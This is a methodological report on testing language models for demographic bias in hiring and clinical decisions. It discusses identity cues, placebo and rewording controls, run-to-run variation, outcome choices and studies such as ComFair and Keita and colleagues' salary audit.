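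A model may penalise a candidate for the added identity or for oversharing, and there is a little evidence for both. *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (2023), an account from NYU Tandon, the engineering school where the team worked, includes some of the reasons that the researchers extracted from Alpaca, a small open model. One was "Because of her pregnancy." Another, about maternity leave, was that such personal information was irrelevant to the job and could look like a liability. Adding a sentence to the base profile about something equally personal and irrelevant, such as moving house, would show how much of the penalty comes from oversharing.

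The parental leave cue was a sentence about spending two years at home with two young children. Claude accepted women less often when their profiles included this sentence, but the sentence also shows that they spent two years without paid work. Testing profiles with an equally long gap for another reason would help separate the effect of parental leave from the effect of the gap. Comparing mothers with fathers who took the same leave would also help, since their time out of work is equal and any remaining difference concerns gender.

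Veldanda and colleagues found no detectable differences by race or gender, but their test could detect only large ones. In the much bigger test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5's answer was yes for only the White-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443, which gives the 2.12-point gap mentioned earlier. A gap of that size would be very hard to detect with the sample Veldanda and colleagues used, which had about 450 named résumés per job category.

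Some hiring systems summarise each résumé before a model makes the decision, and the experiment also showed that the summary may omit the cue. When Veldanda and colleagues asked for summaries, about 2% to 6% of GPT-3.5's mentioned the pregnancy, compared with 80% to 94% of Claude's. For a system that works from summaries like GPT-3.5's, a test on full résumés would overstate how often pregnancy could affect the outcome.

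### Separating a name from the words around it

A real résumé contains several cues at once. To reproduce this, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into twelve versions, one male and one female for each of six groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American. They changed the name and title, the pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and several descriptive phrases, but kept the work history, education and skills the same.

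Five models read every version: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and one small model each from the Llama and Mistral families. Each model responded once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness. In both roles, it estimated a salary, recommended ten jobs and wrote a short assessment of the candidate. The design required nearly 1.5 million requests.

The male versions received higher average salaries in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the female average, and appeared in all six groups. Giving the model the senior role did not reliably reduce the gap.

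The male and female versions differed in more than gender, however. For example, one sentence described women as "caring, supportive, pleasant, and empathetic", while a counterpart described men as "strategic, independent, and driven". A man might be an experienced "senior manager" or "board committee chair", and a woman a "people manager" or "team lead". The researchers chose these phrases because people often describe men and women this way. But some of the men's roles sound more senior, and it isn't bias to estimate a higher salary for a more senior person.

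Their first checks seemed to rule this out, because the choice among the men's phrases and among the women's phrases explained at most 0.3% of the variation in the salary gap. But those checks only compared phrases used for the same gender, so they could not show what would happen if a man received a woman's description.

A follow-up with 300 of the résumés did exactly that. Keita and colleagues combined a male or female header (name, title and pronouns) with male-coded or female-coded wording, which gives four versions of each résumé. They did this for the Black and White groups and four of the models. The table shows how much the estimated salary rose, as a percentage of the average for the original female versions ("n.s." means not statistically significant):

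| Model | Role | Effect of male header | Effect of male-coded wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Recruiter | −0.41 (n.s.) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | Recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | Recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | Recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Senior expert | −0.19 (n.s.) | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek | Senior expert | +0.45 (n.s.) | +1.51 | +1.96 |
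| Llama | Senior expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | Senior expert | +0.47 (n.s.) | +2.85 | +3.32 |

Male-coded wording raised the salary in all eight rows. The male header clearly raised it in four, and in those rows the header accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the total. GPT-4o-mini's result in the main test was misleading on its own. It showed a significant male advantage, but the follow-up found no clear sign that the model responded to the name, title or pronouns.

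The written assessments were even more sensitive to the wording. In the main test, the models used more warm adjectives for women and more assertive ones for men. In the follow-up, the header had a significant effect on only one of 16 measures of warmth and assertiveness, and that effect went against the stereotype. The models were mostly repeating adjectives the researchers had put into the profiles.

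The other words need to be changed, because telling a model to ignore them is not enough. When Keita and colleagues told a model to estimate a salary from the name only, the gap grew in eight of the ten combinations. The model could still read the whole profile, and the instruction may have encouraged it to rely on stereotypes about names.

The racial cues have a similar weakness, and the follow-up did not separate them. The Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions mention a second language. The Black versions mention the National Society of Black Engineers and mentoring in science and engineering, while the White versions mention a university alumni network. Since languages and professional contacts are useful in many jobs, salary differences between these versions can't be attributed to race alone. All five models were well behind the leading ones by November 2026, so the method will stay useful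 longer than the percentages.

### Whether the model recognises the cue

A cue that the model doesn't recognise can't test much. Keita and colleagues therefore showed four of their models 504 of the profiles and asked for the applicant's race or ethnicity, with "cannot tell" as one of the options. The models gave the intended answer this often:

| Intended group | Full profile | Name and title only |
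|---|---|---|
| Arab | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Asian | 99.1% | 81.2% |
| Hispanic | 99.7% | 83.9% |
| Black | 98.5% | 45.8% |
| Native American | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| White | 7.7% | 30.4% |

The models nearly always recognised Black applicants from the full profile, but less than half the time from a name and title alone. Tests that signal race only by name may therefore be weaker than they look. Even from a full profile, the models usually answered "cannot tell" for White applicants, so comparing the Black and White versions in this study is close to comparing a stated race with an unstated one. The White and Native American versions also had the lowest salary ranks on average. Keita and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect how clearly each version signals a minority group.

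Poor recognition does more damage to interactions than to main effects. Suppose a model responds to an identity only when it notices the cue. It notices the disability cue with probability *p* and the orientation cue with probability *q*, independently of each other. If the full effects of the two identities are *A* and *B* and the full interaction is *I*, the average results are:

- disability alone: *pA*
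- orientation alone: *qB*
- both: *pA* + *qB* + *pqI*

The test therefore measures an interaction of *pqI*. In the hypothetical table at the start of this report, the two penalties were 20 and 40 points and the interaction was +10. If the model noticed each cue half the time, the test would measure penalties of 10 and 20 points and an interaction of only +2.5.

A recognition check needs only a few hundred extra questions, but it is an imperfect guide. A model may answer "cannot tell" because its training discourages guesses about race, yet still respond to the name when it sets a salary. Low recognition is a reason to strengthen the cue or add a second one before interpreting a null result.

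### Guesses about what the profile leaves out

A cue can also change what a model assumes about attributes the profile doesn't state. In *Who's Asking?*, Hari, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used questions that a customer or patient might ask, in areas such as finance and healthcare. Each question had a neutral version and nine others that each mentioned a type of disability. The models had to guess the writer's gender, income, education, location and cultural background, choosing between two options for each.

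Mentioning a disability often changed the models' guesses. Llama 3.1 8B guessed "male" for 83% of the neutral questions but 64% of those that mentioned a learning disorder. Qwen 2.5 72B guessed "low income" for under 5% of the neutral questions and 17.6% of those that mentioned a learning disability. Guesses also differed greatly between models. The smallest Qwen model always guessed "male", while the largest did so less than 10% of the time. A tester can't safely assume that a new model will make the same guesses as an old one.

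These are forced choices, so they show what a model guesses when it has to choose. Some models still mostly declined, and Phi 4 Mini gave a definite answer to only 15% of the neutral questions. A model that can guess a person's income doesn't necessarily use that guess when ranking their résumé.

Models also fill in politics and religion when a profile leaves them out. Wang and colleagues asked four models to write profiles of people, specifying only a race, gender or age group. Command R+ made 60% of the White people conservative and none of the Black people. For this model, adding "conservative" to a profile would contradict the default for a Black applicant but would often be redundant for a White one. Names used to signal race can also affect the religion a model fills in. When GPT-4o-mini was given names meant to suggest a White person, it made 80% of the people Jewish, presumably because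 of the particular names on the list.

Guesses like these can produce an interaction by themselves. Imagine a model that gives men an interview rate 10 points higher than women and doesn't react to disability or sexual orientation at all. The résumés leave gender out, so the model guesses:

| Version | Applicants assumed to be men | Resulting gain in interview rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither identity | 80% | 8 points |
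| Disabled | 20% | 2 points |
| Gay | 100% | 10 points |
| Disabled and gay | 100% | 10 points |

The interaction is 10 − 2 − 10 + 8 = +6 points. It arises only because the word "gay" led the model to treat the applicant as a man, but it makes being gay appear to protect disabled applicants. Stating the applicant's gender in every version would remove the effect.

No profile can state everything a model might guess, and trying to state every attribute creates other problems. Hardly any real applicant lists race, religion, income and politics together, and a model may answer differently when a profile departs from a realistic hiring context. Each stated attribute also needs a value. Using the same value in every profile limits the result to people with that value, while varying it multiplies the number of cells in the design.

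Stating an attribute can also remove an effect that the tester wants to measure. Suppose a model marks disabled applicants down because it infers that they are poor. Real applicants would suffer this penalty because they don't put their income on a résumé, but a test that states everyone's income would miss it. An employer checking how a system treats disabled applicants should therefore leave income out. A researcher testing whether the model reacts to disability apart from income should include it. Comparing the two versions shows roughly how much of the penalty depends on the inference about income.

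For most hiring tests, a reasonable compromise is to signal gender through the name and pronouns, since real résumés usually reveal it anyway. The tester can then separately ask the model to guess the main unstated attributes in each cell, with "cannot tell" as an option. If the guesses about an attribute differ between cells, the tester can state that attribute in a second round.

### Whether an identity can change on its own

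Some scholars argue that a tester can never change an identity and hold everything else fixed. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, makes this case in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She and the philosopher Lily Hu extend it to algorithms in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020).

They argue that race and sex are social categories, made up partly of how society treats people and what it expects of them. On this view, race isn't something separate that a tester could change while leaving a person's schooling, neighbourhood and career the same. A tester who holds those things equal has already decided that they aren't part of race. That decision depends on a view of what the category is and which treatment of it is unfair, and experiments can't determine either.

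A tester who compares a mother's parental leave with an equally long career gap taken for another reason treats the gap as separate from motherhood. Yet in many labour markets, time out of work is a large part of how mothers' careers differ from other people's. A model that penalised all gaps equally would therefore pass the test and still put mothers at a disadvantage. The matched disability award raises the same issue, because disabled people hold such awards. If GPT-4 marked award holders down only for seeming like advocates, it would still mainly disadvantage disabled applicants.

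The objection is an even bigger problem for tests of combined identities. An additive prediction assumes that each identity adds its own effect, but "Lakisha" suggests a Black woman, and no part of the name signals only her race.

The usual reply comes from the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016). They accept that nobody can assign a person a different race, but propose treating race as a bundle of elements, such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and name, some of which a researcher can change. For example, an experimenter can randomly choose which name an employer sees and measure how the employer responds. Keita and colleagues interpret their own results this way. They describe a salary gap as a response to the combined cues and say it doesn't isolate the effect of race or gender.

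This reply works well for language models, perhaps better than for employers, because the tester controls every word the model receives. It settles what the test measures, but testers still have to justify their choice of counterpart because the reply doesn't determine which side meanings a fair comparison should hold equal.

The choice of cue also affects how to word a finding. The data can support "GPT-4 ranked this CV lower when it listed four autism-related credentials", but "GPT-4 is biased against autistic people" needs more evidence. The best way to get that evidence is to signal the same identity through several cues with different side meanings. If an interaction appears with a plain label, a club membership and an award, the identity they share is the most likely explanation, whereas an interaction that appears only with the award is probably due to the award itself.

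## Separating the effect of an identity from the effect of extra words

Adding an identity to a profile also adds words. Adding "I am gay" to the payroll worker's application makes it a sentence longer, introduces a remark that few applications contain, and draws attention to something the base profile left out. Any of these changes could affect the model's answer. This problem arises even with a bare label, so it is separate from what an award or a membership conveys.

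*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ordinary rewording changes a model's answers. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model 919 diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender shouldn't matter. Swapping the gender words changed 14.9% of the answers, and rewording one random sentence, with about the same amount of text changed, altered 14.1%. Without that comparison, the 14.9% would look like serious bias. For a 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

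The amount of text changed also matters. Rewording 5% of a medical case changed about 6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on whether the patient could manage at home, and rewording 60% changed about 14%. A control should therefore change roughly as much text as the identity cue does.

Extra words can produce a false interaction, as a second award can when it counts for less than the first. If a model ignores identity but deducts 15 points for the first personal remark and 5 for the second, the false interaction is +10 points, the same as in the hypothetical table at the start of this report.

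Different controls deal with different parts of the problem:

| Control | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged prompt, run again | The same application twice | Random variation between runs |
| Matched rewording | "Six years in payroll" becomes "six years of payroll work" | Sensitivity to small changes in wording |
| Placebo modifier | "I have two brothers" | The effect of adding any personal line |
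| Stated majority value | "I am heterosexual" | The effect of mentioning the attribute |
| Both orders | Disability first, then orientation first | The effect of position |
| Several wordings | "I am gay", "my husband and I" | Dependence on one phrase |

### Repeating the unchanged prompt

Language models often answer the same question differently when asked twice. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models make a series of decisions about 16 invented medical cases, ten times each, with identical wording. Their main model, listed as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different decisions in 8.7% of the comparisons between two runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so a tester can't use a rate measured on another model or question.

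In their small pilot, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid (the US public insurance for people on low incomes) changed 6 of 24 decisions, while repeating the original description changed 5.

Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next word, removed the variation in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. A model on a commercial server still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons, so testers should measure the variation even at temperature 0.

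A changed-answer rate no higher than this background rate does not show that a model is fair. Suppose it says yes with probability *p* to one version of a profile and *q* to the other. Two independent runs, one of each version, disagree with probability:

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*q* − *p*)²

Half the term in square brackets is how often two runs of the same version give different answers, averaged over the two versions. The identity adds only the square of its effect to this rate. If it raises an applicant's chance of an interview from 50% to 60%, the two versions get different answers 50% of the time, exactly as often as two runs of the original would. The count of changed answers therefore misses the 10-point advantage, which is clear from the interview rates.

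It is therefore better to compare the rates, or to check whether the changes mostly go in one direction. In a simulation by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a directional test detected a 10-point shift 94% of the time with 300 cases, but less than 1% of the time with 16. The test almost always missed shifts that went up in half the cases and down in the other half.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) pairs its comparisons by giving both versions of a case the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. It also reports the variation between runs beside each estimate.

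Repeated runs don't control for wording, however. Yang and colleagues compared four kinds of edit on three medical questions and two models, making 24 comparisons. The edit changed the answers more than random variation did in 14 of them, and more than matched rewording did in only two of those 14.

### Rewording and placebo lines

A strict control could hide real bias, so Yang and colleagues also tested their control on a bias they expected to find. They asked two Qwen3 models whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person in a biography to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, and this effect remained clear when compared with the effects of rewording the biography or adding a neutral sentence. In the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. The model usually gave one answer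 such a high probability that a consistent shift towards "nurse" rarely changed it.

The result was different for DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people that an earlier team had used to find discrimination. None of the 14 contrasts was significant when compared with matched rewording. This includes describing the person as Black instead of white, which raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of a yes by up to 1.00, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. However, the test had only 70 scenarios, and Yang and colleagues say that nonsignificant results don't necessarily mean there is no effect.

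The same caution applies to the two DeepSeek percentages. Rewording a profile and changing its gender could each change 14% of answers, but rewording might shift them in different directions while changing the gender shifts them all in the same direction. Only the consistent shift would be a bias. The similar rates show that 14.9% isn't evidence of gender bias by itself, but they don't rule it out.

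When the tester adds a line to a profile, a placebo line is a closer match than rewording because it also adds something new. Bellibatlu and colleagues propose two kinds: a real but medically irrelevant personal detail, and a made-up nationality to test how the model reacts to a rare word. They would count only the part of a difference that exceeds the largest effect produced by either placebo or by repeating the prompt. Rarity is a particular concern with terms like "neurodivergent", which a model has probably seen much less often than "tall" or "married".

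### Stating the majority value

To measure the effect of mentioning sexual orientation or disability at all, the tester needs a version of the profile that states the majority value just as openly. A placebo can't isolate this effect because it doesn't mention the subject. In the GPT-2 study, "straight" changed the predicted jobs almost as often as "gay" did.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) shows the difficulty with an unmarked base profile. It compares a model's urgency ratings for a patient before and after adding a block called "Additional Patient Context", which contains one phrase about the patient. The test ran without random sampling, so a changed rating is a reaction to the block, but a phrase about the patient's favourite food might have had the same effect. Comparing ratings for two phrases in the block, such as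 two races, would remove most of this doubt.

Bellibatlu and colleagues corrected a similar flaw in their design. At first, some patient descriptions included the phrase "with limited English proficiency", and the others didn't mention English. Now every description says either "full English" or "limited English", so the number of words is the same.

The clearest evidence on stated majority values comes from WinoIdentity, a test introduced in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models* (Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). It is built from 1,575 sentences about pairs of workers. In one, a physician sees a nurse and calls her to do CPR, and the model has to say whom "her" refers to. The researchers put an identity word before the worker the pronoun refers to, before the other worker, or before both. They used 25 such words from 10 attributes, including "transgender",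 "poor" and "White". With two pronoun genders, 26 identity options (the 25 words plus an unmarked version) and three placements, there are 1,575 × 2 × 26 × 3 = 245,700 prompts.

The paper defines a model's confidence as the probability it gives to the correct occupation minus the probability it gives to the other one, which runs from −1 to 1. The gap for each attribute is the difference between the highest and lowest average confidence among its groups. When the identity word described the worker the pronoun refers to, the largest gap was 0.40 (reported as 40%), for Mistral 7B, among rich and poor workers with masculine and feminine pronouns. When both workers had an identity word, the largest gap was 0.47, for Mixtral 8x7B on sexual orientation.

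Confidence also fell when the added word named a privileged group, such as "White", "cisgender" or "heterosexual". This happened in every model except Pythia, whose confidence was already low. The drop was generally smaller than for disadvantaged groups, but a tester who compared only "transgender nurse" with "nurse" would have attributed the whole drop to being transgender, including any part caused by the extra word.

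Arif Khan and colleagues also tried nine non-identity words, including "confused", "relaxed" and "normal". The table shows average confidence for both pronouns. Grammar alone determines the answer in the clear sentences, while the ambiguous ones also require knowledge of the world. The disability column averages four words, two of which are "able-bodied" and "neurotypical".

| Model and sentences | No added word | Placebo word | Disability word |
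|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, clear | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B, clear | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 70B, ambiguous | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B, ambiguous | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, ambiguous | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The placebo words produced between 44% and 91% of the fall seen with the disability words. Much of the apparent effect of disability in these sentences would therefore have appeared with almost any adjective.

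Arif Khan and colleagues interpret the general fall as a sign that models rely on memorised text more than on reasoning. The scoring method may be a simpler explanation for much of it. Each prompt ends with "refers to the", and the score depends on the probability that "nurse" comes next. If the sentence mentions a "young nurse", a model may well continue with "young", which lowers its score even though it has chosen the right person. This would explain why Llama 3's average confidence on the clear sentences fell from 0.81 to 0.26 while its accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%. It would also explain why confidence fell only to 0.74 when the identity word described the other worker. Counting "young nurse" as a correct answer would test this.

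The gap of 0.40 between rich and poor groups is more convincing than a comparison with unmarked sentences because every sentence has an added word, but it still lacks a fair placebo figure. The researchers took the largest gap among all the groups for an attribute when they tested identity words, but for placebo words they took the gap between the two pronouns and averaged it over the words. The largest of many gaps will usually exceed an average one even if identity has no special effect. A comparable placebo figure would include gaps between different words, such as the gap between a "confused" man and a "relaxed" woman.

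A stated majority value is an imperfect control too. Few applicants write that they are heterosexual, and "cisgender" is a much rarer word than "White". Testers should use profiles that state the majority value alongside profiles that leave the attribute out. An employer who wants to know what happens to applicants who come out should compare "gay" with orientation unstated, because real applicants choose whether to disclose their orientation.

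### Order and wording

When a profile has two added lines, their order can change the measured interaction. Suppose a model takes 20 points off for disability and 40 for being gay, but gives the second personal line in any profile half its usual weight. An applicant with both lines loses 20 + 20 = 40 points if disability comes first and 40 + 10 = 50 if orientation comes first. Adding the two separate penalties predicts a loss of 60, so the tester finds an interaction of +20 in the first case and +10 in the second.

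Putting the lines in random order is good practice, but it isn't enough here. It gives an average loss of 45 points and a false interaction of +15, because the applicants with one identity have only one added line, which always gets full weight.

As with awards, the solution is to give every profile two lines. The base profile gets two placebo lines, and each profile with one identity gets one placebo line. When the lines are in random order, the disability line lowers the score by 15 points on average and the orientation line by 30. These add up to the 45 points that an applicant with both loses, so the false interaction disappears. The same design also removes the false +10 that came from a penalty for personal remarks.

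A model may also react to the wording of a particular phrase rather than to the identity it names. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) addresses this by repeating its measurements with three independent sets of synonyms. It also replaces the subjects of its sentences with "they" in one version and with phrases like "the person" in another. The pain management audit uses two names for each group, so that a reaction to one name isn't mistaken for a reaction to the group.

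The same approach works for added identities. If three ways of saying that an applicant is gay lower the interview rate by 25, 0 and 3 points, the first phrase needs a closer look. Placebo lines should vary as well, because any one of them could easily have an unusual effect.

### ComFair and its single placebo

The largest recent test of added identities is ComFair, released in October 2026. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, built it by taking single-attribute items from existing bias tests and adding one or more other attributes. In one item, a college counsellor advises a man and a woman, and the woman wants to study maths. The question is which of them wants to study a science or technology subject. ComFair changes the pair to "an Asian man and an Asian woman" and nothing else. The correct answer is still the woman, but in the paper's example, a model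 that had answered the original correctly chose the Asian man.

When an identity is added to a base profile, the rule of minimal change allows only the identity words to differ, so the events, evidence and question stay the same. The rule of no contradiction requires the resulting profile to be natural and plausible, so "female employee" can become "older female employee" but not "child female employee".

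GPT-5.2 inserted the words and checked the results. Two experts then reviewed a random tenth of the items that had passed, and they passed 93.5% of those. If that sample is typical, about 31,000 of the 479,066 finished items break a rule.

The items cover four tasks: recognising a stereotype, selecting an answer, continuing a text and replying in a conversation. For the first two, Zhang and colleagues report two rates:

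- aggravation = P(wrong after the addition | right before it)
- masking = P(right after the addition | wrong before it)

When adding an identity turns a wrong answer into a right one, the researchers call it masking, because the added identity can hide a failure that the original item revealed. Measuring how often answers change in each direction is useful because an average can conceal these changes. When the researchers added "Black" to gender items in the recognition task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 (an accuracy score from 0 to 1) rose from 0.471 to 0.641. However, about 34% of its right answers became wrong, while 44% of its wrong answers became right.

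The two rates have different denominators, so readers can't subtract one from the other. In the selection task, adding "White" corrected 100% of GPT-5-mini's errors and made only 2% of its right answers wrong, but the model's score still fell slightly because it had made so few errors that 2% of its right answers was a larger number. In the two writing tasks, the names of these rates refer instead to the average size of the increases and of the decreases in a bias score that GPT-5.2 assigns.

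Random variation also changes some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Each model answered each item only once, at temperature 0, so we can't separate the published rates from the background rate that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured.

The researchers did check whether any added word would have the same effect. For five models, they put "standing" where "White" or "Black" had gone in the selection task. The table shows the change in F1:

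| Model | "White" | "Black" | "standing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat | +0.0647 | +0.1741 | −0.0197 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | +0.0344 | +0.1184 | −0.0059 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.0159 | +0.2012 | −0.0362 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.0109 | +0.0155 | +0.0218 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.0023 | +0.0006 | +0.0007 |
| **Mean** | **+0.0247** | **+0.1020** | **−0.0079** |

Subtracting the placebo's effect leaves +0.0326 for "White" and +0.1098 for "Black". Zhang and colleagues conclude that an extra word alone doesn't explain the shifts. This seems right for "Black" in three of the models, where its effect is far larger than that of "standing", but the two Qwen models show no sign of such a difference.

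The evidence for "White" is much weaker. In GPT-5-mini, "standing" moved the score more than "White" did, and in the opposite direction. With only one placebo word, the tester can't tell whether its shift of −0.0362 is typical of a meaningless addition or peculiar to "standing", which describes what people are doing at that moment. Twenty placebo words would give a range, and the tester could check whether "White" falls outside it. The difference between "Black" and "White", 0.077 on average, doesn't depend on the placebo, because both words state a race.

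A more serious problem is that the placebo test is inconsistent with the main results for the same task. In the main results, GPT-5-mini scored 0.988 on gender items before any addition, so its score could not rise by 0.2012 when the maximum is 1. The average changes across the same five models were only −0.008 for "White" and −0.002 for "Black", no larger than the effect of "standing". The placebo test must have used different items or different scoring, so it can't support the main selection results.

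ComFair also compares how the ten models rank before and after the additions, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Zhang and colleagues report that rankings often became unstable, sometimes more so with several added attributes. Rankings based on their recognition scores for gender items look more stable. By a rough calculation, the correlation is about 0.98 after adding "White" and 0.92 after adding "Black". Models with nearly equal scores are also likely to switch places. Ranking the models after adding a placebo word would show how much of the instability comes from identity.

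### Contradictory and implausible combinations

Crossing every value of one attribute with every value of another can produce profiles that make no sense, such as a man described as lesbian. Dropping that combination leaves an empty cell, so the interaction between gender and "lesbian" can't be estimated. The empty cell can also distort main effects. Suppose a model selects 60% of women and 50% of men for interviews, regardless of orientation. In a test with equal numbers of straight and bisexual men and women, plus lesbian women, the average is 60% for "lesbian" and 55% for the other two orientations. Lesbians appear to have a 5-point advantage, but the difference is due to gender. Comparing lesbians only with other women removes this apparent advantage.

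Uneven gaps in the items may have affected ComFair's results. When the researchers added "female" to race items in the recognition task, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.863 to 0.886, although its aggravation and masking rates were both zero. A score can't change if no answer does, so the two scores presumably cover different sets of items. A tester who drops combinations should calculate every comparison from the items that both versions share.

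Keeping a contradictory profile causes a different problem, because the contradiction exists only in the cell that combines "man" and "lesbian". If neither identity affects a model's score, but the model takes 15 points off any profile that seems to contain a mistake, all 15 points will appear as an interaction between gender and orientation. One possible control is a contradiction unrelated to identity, such as a résumé that describes the same job as both full-time and part-time. If that lowers the score by a similar amount, the result for the "lesbian man" is weak evidence of bias about gender or orientation.

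Many combinations are merely unusual, and those should stay in the test. Black conservatives exist, even though Command R+ never generated one when prompted to describe Black people. People with uncommon combinations are also among those a test of single identities is most likely to miss. A model may respond to the rarity of the combination as well as to the identities, but real applicants would face that response too.

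Letting a language model decide which combinations are plausible is therefore risky, because its judgement may follow the same stereotypes that the test is meant to detect. ComFair's experts reviewed only items that GPT-5.2 had accepted, so their pass rate can't show whether GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected others. It is safer to exclude only combinations that are impossible by definition, have a person review the exclusions, and publish the list of them with the results.

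## Choosing the task and the outcome to measure

A tester who has written the profiles still has to decide what to ask the model about them. For the payroll worker's application, the model could give a yes or no, a score out of 100, a choice between him and another applicant, or a written assessment. Each outcome reveals some kinds of bias and misses others:

| Outcome | What it detects best | How it fails |
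|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Differences in who gets an interview | Shows nothing if nearly every profile gets the same answer |
| Score | Differences too small to change a decision | Scores bunch together, often near the top |
| Ranking, or choice between two | Preferences between nearly equal candidates | The order of the candidates can determine the result |
| Confidence (probability of an answer) | Shifts that leave the answer unchanged | Reacts to wording, and a shift may never affect anyone |
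| Multiple-choice question | Use of a stereotype in place of evidence | Cautious models answer "unknown", which leaves little to compare |
| Free text | Stereotypes, condescension, misplaced praise | A person or another model has to judge the text |

### Decisions and scores

A yes-or-no decision most closely matches what happens to a real applicant, but it can hide a preference when the answer is already nearly certain. Suppose a cue raises the log-odds of an interview by 0.5. It would raise an interview rate of 50% to 62%, but a rate of 95% to only 97%. Two testers could therefore find gaps of 12 and 2 percentage points in the same model only because one used stronger résumés.

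For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. Most versions suggested one of five backgrounds (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese) through community activities and interests. The résumés met every essential requirement but only 80% to 90% of the desirable ones, to leave the models room to mark them up or down. Most of the nine models still shortlisted every candidate, so their shortlisting decisions couldn't show any difference between backgrounds.

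Scores out of 100 were little more informative. Chen and Xiao could rule out any shared difference between minority and Anglo candidates larger than 0.13 points. Whether a difference that small matters depends on how widely the scores spread. If a model gives almost every competent applicant an 85, a tenth of a point could decide who makes the shortlist. A tester can check this by including a known difference in quality, such as two fewer years of experience, and comparing its effect with that of the identity. Bertrand and Mullainathan did something similar when they compared the racial gap with the effect of extra experience. Keita and colleagues used salary estimates, which at least have no fixed maximum.

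The opposite problem is a model that rejects everyone. In one condition of *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly every candidate, so they used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that condition.

Such limits can also produce a false interaction. If the base profile has an interview rate of 50% and each of two identities lowers it by 30 points, the additive prediction for both is −10%. The actual rate can't fall below 0%, so the test will find an interaction of at least +10 points however the model treats the combination. Testers can prevent most of this by using a small pilot run to pick applications that the model selects for interview perhaps 60% to 80% of the time, which leaves room for two moderate penalties to add up.

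The probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers can shift even when its decision stays the same, as they did in the professor-or-nurse test by Yang and colleagues. Many commercial services don't provide these probabilities. A model can state its confidence as a number instead, but these numbers can cluster around a few values, as other scores can.

Testers need to decide how to handle refusals before the test begins. Gao and colleagues excluded any response that contained neither "yes" nor "no". This does no harm if such responses are rare and equally common in every cell, but otherwise it can create a gap in acceptance rates. For example, a model might accept 50 of the 100 applications in each cell, but decline to answer for 20 disabled gay applicants it would otherwise have rejected. If the tester drops those 20, the acceptance rate for that cell becomes 50 out of 80, or 62.5%,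 and disabled gay applicants appear to have an advantage of 12.5 points. It is safer to report the refusal rate for each cell and repeat the analysis with refusals counted as rejections, since an applicant may not get an interview if the model gives no answer.

### Choosing between two candidates

Asking a model to choose between two résumés avoids bunched scores, because even a slight preference can settle the choice. But when the candidates are nearly identical, almost anything else can settle it too.

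Chen and Xiao tested this on nine models with 41,717 paired comparisons. They matched each résumé with a copy that lacked the activities and interests section, and showed every pair in both orders. Some prompts forbade a tie, some allowed one and some encouraged one. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time. When they couldn't, the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first.

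When forced to choose, the models also favoured the longer résumé. They picked versions with activities that suggested no particular background 64.8% of the time, and versions that suggested one of the five backgrounds, including Anglo, between 58.8% and 63.4% of the time. The models therefore seem to have rewarded the extra section more than they penalised any minority.

When the models had to choose between an Anglo candidate and another candidate, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, where 1 means equal treatment. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The disparity disappeared when the models could declare a tie, and Chen and Xiao call it spurious.

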